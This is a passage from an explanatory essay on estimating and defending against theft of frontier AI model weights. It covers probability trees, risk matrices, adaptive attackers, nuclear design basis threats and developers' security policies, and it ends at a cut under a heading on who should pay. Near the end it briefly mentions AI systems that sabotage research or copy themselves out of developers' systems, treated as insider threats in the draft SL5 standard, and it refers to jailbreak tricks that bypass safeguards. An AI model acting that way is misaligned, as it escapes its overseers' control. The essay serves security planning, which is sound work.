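The chance of theft by at least one route is then 0.34 per cent a year. The 0.5 per cent comes from the base rate for insiders. The 30 per cent is the share of hidden drives that an exit search misses, and the 19 per cent is the chance that an intruder defeats a site with an effectiveness of 0.81. The 1 per cent is a placeholder for the rate of attempted break-ins, because nobody has published one for model weights.

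The tree leaves out remote hacking and stolen shipments, so it counts their probability as zero. The 0.34 per cent is therefore only the chance of theft by insiders or physical intruders, and the overall chance of losing the weights is higher. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that numerical methods are no better than simpler ones at revealing a factor everyone forgot.

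### Dependence between the routes

Suppose one in ten intrusions has inside help that defeats detection, and these intrusions always succeed. The average chance of success rises from 19 to 27 per cent (0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 100), and the yearly chance of theft by intruders rises from 0.19 to 0.27 per cent. This brings the total for both routes to 0.42 per cent.

The planner can give collusion a separate branch to avoid counting assisted intrusions in both estimates. This branch can also include helpers outside the fifty, such as a guard.

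When the chances are small, dependence between alternative routes hardly changes the total. However closely the insider and intruder routes are linked, the chance of at least one theft is between 0.27 per cent, the larger of the two routes' chances, and 0.42 per cent, their sum.

Dependence between steps matters much more when an attacker has to complete all of them. Suppose the drives are encrypted and intruders have a 10 per cent chance of getting the key. If the steps are independent, multiplying 0.27 per cent by 0.1 gives a combined chance of 0.027 per cent. But if an inside helper can always supply the key, the chance is about 0.12 per cent, more than four times as high. The encryption still works against burglars without inside help, but they were the less dangerous group.

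An intelligence service that targets the developer can also raise both attempt rates at once. If all attempts happen in the one year in ten when a service targets the developer, the chance of theft in such a year is 4.2 per cent, although the long-run average is still 0.42 per cent.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the total of 0.42 per cent changes when one input changes at a time. Each input is set to a tenth of its estimate and then to ten times its estimate, capped at 100 per cent.

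| Input | Estimate | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempted intrusion | 1% | 0.18% | 2.9% |
| Chance of an insider attempt | 0.5% | 0.29% | 1.8% |
| Chance that an unaided intrusion succeeds | 19% | 0.27% | 1.15% |
| Share of intrusions with inside help | 10% | 0.35% | 1.15% |
| Chance that an insider attempt succeeds | 30% | 0.29% | 0.77% |

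The attempt rates affect the total most because they are low enough to rise tenfold, while a 30 per cent chance of success can only slightly more than triple before reaching 100 per cent. The attempt rates are also placeholders, so timing the guards more precisely would do little to make the total more accurate, although it might show the developer how to reduce it.

To calculate an expected loss, a planner also needs to estimate the cost of a theft by either route. If a theft would cost an illustrative $1 billion, the expected loss is $4.2 million a year. If it would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $42 million, a larger change than any in the table. Estimates of the harm from a stolen model could easily differ tenfold. The expected loss also doesn't distinguish losing $4.2 million every year from a small chance of losing $1 billion at once, which many companies wouldn't survive.

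### Number ranges

A single figure such as 0.42 per cent suggests far more knowledge than the planner has. Suppose the planner is 90 per cent sure that the intrusion attempt rate is right to within a factor of ten, and equally sure that the chance of success is right to within a factor of three. Multiplying the two extremes would allow an error of 30 times in either direction, but both inputs are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

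10^√[(log₁₀ 10)² + (log₁₀ 3)²] ≈ 13

The 0.27 per cent for intruders then becomes a range of about 0.02 to 3.5 per cent. For larger trees, planners usually have a computer draw each input at random from its range thousands of times and record the result each time.

Uncertainty of a factor of three to ten or more is common even in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), so such a wide range isn't a sign of failure. A much narrower range for espionage would need a good explanation.

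The same review gives an example of false precision. In a demonstration with made-up data for central Chicago, officials calculated that protective measures had changed a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, and called this "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". If each index was accurate only to within 20 per cent, the true values could be 63 before the measures and 55 after them, which would reverse the result. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the 31 per cent referred to money, casualties or something else.

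### Probability words

Many readers prefer words to numbers. US intelligence analysts take their terms for probability from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which divides the range from 1 to 99 per cent into seven bands and gives each band two equivalent terms.

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
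| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

The developer's 0.42 per cent annual chance of theft is below the bottom of this scale. The five-year chance, 2.1 per cent, counts as "remote", and the 27 per cent chance that an attempted intrusion succeeds counts as "unlikely". All three figures describe the same building and staff. For a rare theft, the planner should write "about 1 in 240 per year" and use the scale's words only for the conditional estimates.

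The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how far analysts trust the basis for their judgement, and bars them from stating both in the same sentence. A planner could write, "The chance of a successful intrusion this year is about 0.3 per cent. Confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody knows how often intruders try." Without the second sentence, a manager might find the low figure more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

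Words without agreed numbers are riskier. In a survey in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible". Even an official scale may not solve this if analysts don't use it. A writer in The Cipher Brief argues that they seldom consult the directive's bands and find them cumbersome. This is one person's opinion, but a short rating that includes a number avoids the problem.

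### Scores that look like numbers

Many organisations rate likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Krisper objects that these scores only rank risks. A 4 is higher than a 2 but isn't necessarily twice as high, so the product has no clear meaning.

The choice of numbers can even change which risk ranks first. Suppose theft of the weights has the lowest likelihood and the highest consequence, while petty theft from the office is second-lowest on both. If the five levels are numbered from 1 to 5, theft of the weights scores 1 × 5 = 5 and petty theft scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the same levels are numbered from 0 to 4, theft of the weights scores 0 × 4 = 0 and petty theft scores 1 × 1 = 1, so petty theft ranks first.

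### Coloured matrices and Cox's proof

A risk matrix avoids multiplication by giving each combination of likelihood and consequence a colour, usually green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

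One of his examples, which Krisper retells, uses a US military standard. A machine that leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but the first machine gets a medium rating because each one-ounce leak is negligible. The second gets a high rating because each leak is bigger, although that machine loses less than a fifth as much fuel.

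The proof applies to any matrix whose colours are supposed to reflect probability multiplied by consequence:

1. Draw consequence along the bottom and probability up the side. All the points with the same risk r lie on the curve probability = r ÷ consequence, which slopes downwards.
2. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow such a curve.
3. Take two neighbouring cells with different colours, and draw the curve through the middle of their shared border. It passes through both cells.
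4. Some points in the lower-rated cell are above the curve, and some in the higher-rated cell are below it. The matrix therefore puts those pairs in the wrong order.

Better colouring can't remove these errors, but it can confine them to neighbouring categories. Cox set three requirements: every red risk should exceed every green one, a small change shouldn't turn green directly into red, and equal risks at the two extremes should share a colour as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

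This is a problem for a developer of frontier models. If the three rows divide the range from zero to 100 per cent equally, a 0.42 per cent annual probability of weight theft falls in the bottom row and has to be green, however severe the consequences.

Matrices do worst when the most damaging events are also the rarest. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits probability and consequence at 0.5, and rates a risk low if both are low and medium if only one is. Suppose also that probability always equals 0.75 minus consequence. A risk with a consequence of 0.1 and a probability of 0.65 is rated medium, and the product of the two is 0.065. A risk with a consequence of 0.3 and a probability of 0.45 is rated low, but the product is 0.135. In this example every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so ranking them at random would be better. Security risks often follow a similar pattern, with lost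 badges far more common than stolen models.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. More serious infections were generally rarer, as in Cox's worst case, but the matrix's colours still ranked the real infections sensibly. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data. Their matrix used logarithmic bands, which separate rare events much better than bands of equal width, but its green category still covered a thousandfold range of risk.

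They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that filling one in can start a useful conversation about what might go wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first. These are fair reasons to use a matrix in a workshop, where a guard, an engineer and a lawyer may disagree about a cell's rating and discover why. They don't justify choosing between a $2 million fence and a $2 million vetting programme because one risk is red and the other yellow.

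Users also have to colour the matrix consistently, and JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the published papers it examined did not. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) suggests building multi-level warnings from probability forecasts, partly so that people can check the warnings against what happens. That would improve storm warnings, but model thefts are too rare for anyone to check the accuracy of theft warnings soon.

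### When the attacker responds to the defences

Careful presentation can't fix a formula that is wrong for the attacker. A fixed attempt rate suits earthquakes, which happen regardless of a building's defenses, but not an intelligence service, which can study the building and then choose a route, a date or a different target.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can become wrong when attackers learn of it. Attackers may avoid the attack that defenders consider most likely because they expect strong defences there, which reduces its probability to zero. Or, if they are unsure what would work, they may copy the defenders' ranking and carry out the attack at the top of it.

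Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also do research. In another example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the formula favours defending B heavily.

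But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. B would work 60 per cent of the time, and in those cases the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while defending both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The original probabilities were accurate, but they did not account for what the attacker would learn before choosing.

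An attacker can also wait for a night when the guards are slower. Suppose the invented data centre has its slower guards, with an effectiveness of 0.45, on one night in ten. Intruders who choose a night at random succeed about 23 per cent of the time, but those who know the rota and wait for that night succeed 55 per cent of the time. The chance of success "given an attempt" therefore depends on who makes the attempt and how patient they are.

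Improving one defence may also push attackers towards another route. Suppose the developer reduces the average success rate of intrusions from 27 to 10 per cent. If attempt rates stay the same, its total risk falls from 0.42 to 0.25 per cent a year. If every would-be intruder instead turns to bribing staff, which works 30 per cent of the time, the total is 0.45 per cent, slightly more than before the upgrade. The actual risk is probably between 0.25 and 0.45 per cent, since a gang of burglars may have no way to recruit an engineer.

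Past success rates can mislead for a similar reason. In Brown and Cox's invented data, attack B was about twice as likely to succeed as attack A among both skilled and ordinary attackers. But A succeeded 46 per cent of the time overall and B only 11 per cent, because skilled attackers had mostly tried A and ordinary ones had mostly tried B. The overall rates therefore make A look like the weak point. A planner who compares known break-ins with known insider thefts could easily make the same mistake.

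The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's 2006 assessment for mathematical errors and for models far more detailed than the available data could support. It also objected that the assessment treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, unaffected by how much damage an attack would do.

The council's 2010 review accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise the problem. But it concluded that multiplying them is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three factors depend on one another.

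In the 2010 article that Brown and Cox were answering, Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a flood, depends on what the analyst currently knows. That is a reasonable account of probability, and a board needs some estimate to set a budget. But the estimate is less reliable for predicting what a new defence will achieve, because the defence may change the attacker's choice.

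The objection applies more to some thieves than to others. A resentful engineer who copies a file in the week before resigning probably hasn't compared the developer's physical security with its staff vetting, so a base rate is a reasonable guide. It is a poor guide to a foreign service, which can make that comparison if it has a year to plan.

### Alternatives to a fixed attack probability

The council recommended exploring models that represent the attacker's decisions, including game-theoretic ones. In the simplest version, the attacker picks the route most likely to work, and the defender spends money to lower that route's chance of success as far as possible. Suppose the developer's budget can reduce the success rates of the insider and intruder routes, now 30 and 27 per cent, by a total of 20 percentage points. Spending all of it on securing the building against intruders leaves the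 insider route at 30 per cent. The best split lowers both routes to 18.5 per cent.

A game model requires the planner to know what the attacker wants, what resources the attacker has and what the attacker is likely to find out. If these are guesses, a sophisticated model makes them harder to notice. The council's complaint that the 2006 assessment was too detailed is a good reason to keep a game model small.

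Brown and Cox prefer robust planning, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, that defence is protecting against both attacks, because no successful attack can then kill more than 200,000 people. Robust planning doesn't require one correct probability, but it can be expensive, and the result depends on what the defender lists. If the list includes seizure by an army, the developer may spend its whole budget on an event that almost certainly won't happen.

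A rating can also omit the attempt rate and give only the chance that an attempt would succeed, as in "A skilled team that attempts a break-in has a 27 per cent chance of success." As with path analysis, managers can't use such a rating to choose between guards and vetting. It also leaves out deterrence, which may be a large part of the reason for having visible guards.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a cruder compromise for some of its security grants. According to the 2010 review, it cut the weight of threat in its formula from 0.20 to 0.10 so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. A smaller weight reduces the influence of the threat estimate whether the estimate is good or bad.

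For the invented developer, it makes sense to use yearly probabilities for lone insiders and ordinary burglars, and conditional ratings for states. Adding the two would produce a meaningless total. The planner can then test each proposed defence by asking where a capable attacker would go next.

### What a usable rating states

A rating needs a range, supporting evidence, an author and a date, as well as the attacker, target, period and condition, before others can use or check it. The entries below are illustrative.

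| Item | Example for the invented developer |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A skilled team entering the building, with inside help in one attempt out of ten |
| Target | Drives holding the full 2-terabyte file, taken out of the data centre |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Condition | None; the chance includes whether anyone tries |
| Range | 0.02 to 3.5 per cent, with a best estimate of 0.27 per cent |
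| Evidence | Sensor trials and guard drills for the chance of success; no data for the attempt rate |
| Author | Head of physical security |
| Date | 15 December 2026 |

The evidence entry should separate measurements from assumptions. Directive 203 requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong, and identify signs that would change their judgement. Here the planner would say that the estimate depends on a 1 per cent attempt rate, and that a 10 per cent rate would raise the estimate to 2.7 per cent.

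Naming the author gives readers someone to question and lets the developer compare that person's estimates with later events. If several people contributed, the rating should also record any serious disagreement. The 2010 review recommended that officials document dissenting views and explain whether they came from different information or assumptions.

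## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Even with a good rating, managers still have to decide which attackers the developer must be able to stop, and which it will leave to somebody else or accept as a risk. Nuclear regulators make this choice in writing, and US agencies make a similar one for federal offices. AI developers make it in their safety policies, usually in vaguer terms.

### The design basis threat at nuclear plants

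The NRC writes the design basis threat for US commercial nuclear plants. It has kept such threats in its regulations since 1979 and revises them when it thinks the danger has changed. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* sets out one for sabotage that could release radiation and another for the theft of nuclear material. In other countries, a national authority usually writes the design basis threat with help from the police and intelligence services.

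The public text describes the attackers in general terms. They are well trained, know which equipment to attack, and may split up to enter at several points. They carry automatic weapons and explosives and may bring a vehicle bomb. An insider may help them actively, for example by disabling alarms, or passively, by supplying information. The text also covers cyberattacks and insiders acting alone. The 2007 revision added attackers "willing to kill or be killed" and assaults from the water, but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

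The NRC keeps the number of attackers and their exact equipment secret, and shares them only with people who need them to design or test a plant's defences. Watchdog groups reported that before 2001 the rule assumed about three attackers and one insider. Secrecy stops attackers from bringing one more person than the guards can handle, but it means the public can't judge whether the number is high enough.

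The number of attackers in the design basis threat can decide whether a site passes. Suppose, for illustration, that guards reach the intruders in time with probability 0.9, and then overpower five of them with probability 0.9 but ten with probability 0.4. With the same guards and fences, the site's effectiveness is 0.81 if the design basis threat has five attackers and 0.36 if it has ten.

Regulators can therefore come under pressure to choose an attacker the industry can afford to stop. The NRC bases its requirements on its own assessment of plants' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). But in 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the NRC had changed some of its threat specialists' proposals after the industry objected. This gave the impression that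 the changes reflected what plants could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might do.

### Attackers left to the state

A 1967 rule, 10 CFR 50.13, limits which attackers a nuclear plant's owner has to stop. Applicants for a reactor licence need not protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", according to the text reprinted in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (2025). The rule followed an opponent's objection that two reactors in Florida were too exposed to an attack from Cuba. Regulators replied that defending the country was the government's job, and a federal court agreed in 1968. NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* contains a similar exclusion for standard reactor designs and early site permits.

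The boundary is hard to draw, because a terrorist group can also be an enemy of the United States. In practice, the design basis threat sets the boundary because it defines what plants must defeat. The NRC limited it to attackers a private security force could reasonably be expected to stop, and left attacks by aircraft mainly to the military and aviation authorities. Two campaign groups challenged the revised rule in Public Citizen's *Petition for Review* (2007), but the court rejected the petition in 2009.

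A planner may leave an attacker out of the design basis threat because someone else is responsible for defending against that attacker. The planner should still include the attacker in the estimate of total risk, because the exclusion doesn't mean that an attack is unlikely.

### How federal buildings record the risk they accept

The US government created the Interagency Security Committee in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, to set security standards for civilian federal buildings. The committee's method sets a different level of protection for each building.

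Assessors first give the building 1 to 4 points on each of five factors: the importance of its work, its symbolic value, the number of people in it, its size, and threats to its tenants. The total determines a facility security level from I to IV, which the assessors can raise or lower by one level if they explain why. Level V is for exceptionally important buildings. Each level has a baseline set of protective measures.

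The committee also maintains a restricted report on roughly thirty kinds of harmful event, with a baseline threat estimate for each. Assessors raise or lower the estimates to suit the building, then check whether the baseline measures are adequate. Representatives of the agencies in the building decide what to install. If they reject a measure or can't afford it, they must document the reason and the risk they are accepting. The process starts again every three to five years, depending on the building's level.

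The scoring doesn't suit data centres. A building with fewer than 100 people in it gets 1 point for population, so even with full marks on the other four factors, it totals 17, one point short of level IV. The invented developer's data centre would therefore start no higher than level III, however valuable the weights stored there.

Recording who accepted each risk is the most useful part of the method for an AI developer, but it works only if those people complete the record. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had not responded to more than half of some 25,000 security recommendations for federal buildings. The buildings were still exposed to those risks, though nobody had formally accepted them.

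### The choice in AI developers' frameworks

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable, and most of their commitments are voluntary. In nearly all of them, the company writes its own design basis threat and decides whether its defenses meet it.

The next table compares Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (early 2025).

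| Developer | Insiders | States | What triggers more security | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps its 2025 protections, which excluded staff with access to systems that process weights | Recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for the most dangerous models, without promising it alone | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
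| OpenAI | Lists types of control, but not which insiders they should stop | Names no class of state attacker | "High" or "Critical" capability | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, and SL3 for speeding up AI research | Recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research | "Critical capability levels" | Internal governance bodies |
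| Meta | Limits access to a core team, or to a few experts at the top level | Names no class of state attacker | "High" or "Critical" risk | Senior leaders |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with a threat estimate because it uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But SL2 excludes insiders by design, so such a model might meet the recommendation without any protection from the fifty people who can reach its weights.

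Meta's promise is the most heavily qualified. The company says that at its highest risk level it will stop development and prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A planner can't test a defence against that standard, because what it requires changes with the budget.

OpenAI's framework stands out because it applies to models before release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, praises it for requiring extra safeguards during the development of any model that reaches or is forecast to reach Critical capability. But the essay calls the details of those safeguards vague or missing. It adds that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would reveal such a capability.

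### Insiders under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's framework was unusually specific about attackers, and the company changed that part shortly before using it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

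Under the ASL-3 security standard, the company promised that the weights would be "highly protected" from criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, among others. The standard also covered broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and state programmes that specifically targeted the company, including through insiders. A higher standard, ASL-4, was meant to protect against theft by states.

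A footnote then narrowed the promise about employees. It committed the company to "robust controls" against basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excluded sophisticated insiders, who have continuous access to those systems or can request temporary access. Before 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated insider, whoever they worked for. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision.

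This exclusion would be a major one for the invented developer. All fifty people with access to the weights are sophisticated insiders under the footnote, so the standard would not cover any of the 0.15 per cent yearly chance of theft by this group. It would still cover employees who first had to break into the system, but they would find it much harder to steal the weights.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic prepared them because upcoming models were increasingly likely to need them. Critics thought the timing suggested that the company couldn't meet the earlier standard. That is possible, but the timing doesn't prove it. The company might have met the earlier standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and outsiders had no way to check.

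Critics also argued that excluding employees from the threat model weakens protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers were in scope, and they often take over an employee's account. A hacker who controls the account of one of the fifty employees has that person's access. A company can still stop some hackers by noticing an unfamiliar device or location, though this wouldn't catch a malicious employee. But a company that has excluded employees has less reason to build controls that would stop both, such as a cap on copying.

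Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared trick for bypassing those safeguards was a likelier cause than theft. The few employees able to steal the model therefore added little to the risk. For automated research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

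The first argument is reasonable if a stolen model stays with one thief. It is weaker if the thief publishes the file, as happened with the leaked LLaMA weights, because anyone can then use the model without safeguards. The second argument depends on what a rival or a state could do with a model that speeds up AI research. Critics expected such a model to be well worth stealing, and ASL-3 had to protect models until they reached the much higher ASL-4 threshold.

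### Who counts as an insider

A later dispute showed how much depended on the definition. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies run data centres that host Anthropic's models, so their executives could arrange physical access to the machines. Habryka thought an attempt to steal the weights was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider one worthwhile within a year.

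Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was out of scope after the May change. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took the word to mean the company's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100.

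At the illustrative rate of one attempt per 10,000 people per year, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 0.5 to 1 per cent for a group of 50 to 100 people and 18 to 26 per cent for a group of 2,000 to 3,000. Most people in the larger group probably couldn't get the file out, and Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access at all. But he said he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems that process weights instead of to the weights themselves. The sentence can't serve as a design basis threat if a senior employee and an informed critic can read it this differently.

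### What version 3 of the policy changed

Karnofsky took the dispute as further evidence that such detailed commitments were a bad idea, and said he would push for a clearer policy. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the UK research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could, as a last resort, have had to delete the weights of a model it failed to secure.

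The new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Stronger security, roughly at SL4, appears only among the recommendations, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. For models that could automate that research, the policy also recommends protection from malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

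The policy now addresses insiders who are more dangerous than those ASL-3 covered, but it makes weaker commitments about them. It no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope, and it states that Anthropic can't follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. The company's own plan for insiders is to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. This monitoring may detect a thief, but the policy doesn't specify how quickly it would do so.

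Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason, arguing that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful rivals continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols as It Waits to Find Out*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised the company for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

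Competition from rivals is a stronger argument against pausing than against security. A pause may let a competitor overtake the company, but a better-guarded data centre mostly requires money and some of the researchers' time. It also keeps the model from the less careful rivals the company is worried about.

The new policy does improve disclosure. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review it if the models are highly capable and the public version omits important information. About once a year, a separate review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its defences work.

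### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company defines a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. The measures include background checks for people who could get access to the weights.

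This comes close to requiring a written design basis threat, although the company writes it and includes a state attacker only if it expects one. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance with the Act in another way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law mentions insiders but lets each developer decide how much protection to provide. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state. Theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury, so a theft with no known victims might never be reported to the authorities under this law.

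New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California in requiring developers to publish a framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Neither state tells developers which class of attacker to stop, so a developer might satisfy both by publishing an honest framework that commits to stopping only amateurs.

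### Where companies stand

There are few public estimates of companies' actual security, and none is based on a published audit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, slightly higher than Lisa Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 that most were between SL2 and SL3. The essay gives no method for its estimate, so the difference is weak evidence that companies' security has improved.

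The essay describes several lapses at AI companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor's access. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program and information about Mythos Preview. None of these lapses involved the theft of weights, so they are better evidence of how careful the companies are in general than of how well they protect the weights.

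However, the essay notes that Anthropic allows only approved software to run on staff devices, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also caps outgoing data, but in the network rather than in hardware as SL4 requires. A company can have some SL4 measures without meeting SL3. RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders, and a company whose own standard doesn't cover attacks by employees with access to the weights isn't claiming to do that, even if its controls would stop many of them.

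Experts agree more about the top of the scale, SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, states that current best practice at AI companies doesn't reach SL5. The institute expects that, without a change of course, AI systems will be automating AI research before anyone reaches that level.

### The strongest attacker in the draft SL5 standard

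The draft SL5 standard describes the most demanding attacker that planners have seriously proposed that AI developers defend against. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack in RAND's top class, OC5, comparable to one by 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

Spread over 1,000 people and four years, $1 billion is $250,000 per person per year, most of which would go on salaries and equipment. The access that the state already has may therefore matter more than the budget. If it already has an agent at a chip supplier, for example, the budget wouldn't reflect that part of the threat to the developer.

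This attacker may also want to steal research secrets, corrupt a model through its training data, or stop the developer from using it, and the draft covers all three. It treats an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems as another kind of insider. Many of the draft's defences against states would also work against such a system, and a later version will probably add measures specifically for it.

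The draft is meant for only some models, and each organisation decides which of its own need this protection. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors, although the draft says that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement should make the requirements more practical. It also gives companies some influence over the defences they would have to pay for, as with the NRC's rule.

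### Defending against states now or later

The case for starting now rests on how long stronger security takes to prepare and how fast AI is advancing. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. If a company tests its models every six months and then takes six months to activate stronger security, a dangerous capability could appear just after one test and remain underprotected for a year. At that pace, capabilities would double three times in that year.

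One reason to wait before defending against states is that today's models may not help them do much harm. Anthropic gave this reason for excluding targeted state attacks from ASL-3, subject to further tests. Karnofsky argued that at this level of capability the main danger comes from individuals and small groups, whom less expensive security can mostly stop. A state with a strong AI programme may also be able to train a similar model within months. A company that spends heavily on SL5 today might build the wrong defences, because chips and research methods are changing quickly.

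Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI policy in general, where acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. In security against states, a developer that builds defences too early wastes money but can relax the rules later, while one that builds them too late can't recover stolen weights. This favours starting early on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, even if the developer delays the rules that slow researchers down.

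*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a compromise in which companies first protect their riskiest internal models, including versions with the safeguards removed, against at least OC4 attackers. These models serve far fewer people than a public chatbot, so strict limits would disrupt less work. This is a sensible place to start, but companies can't indefinitely delay protecting public models, which can be just as dangerous once a thief removes their safeguards.

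### Who should pay

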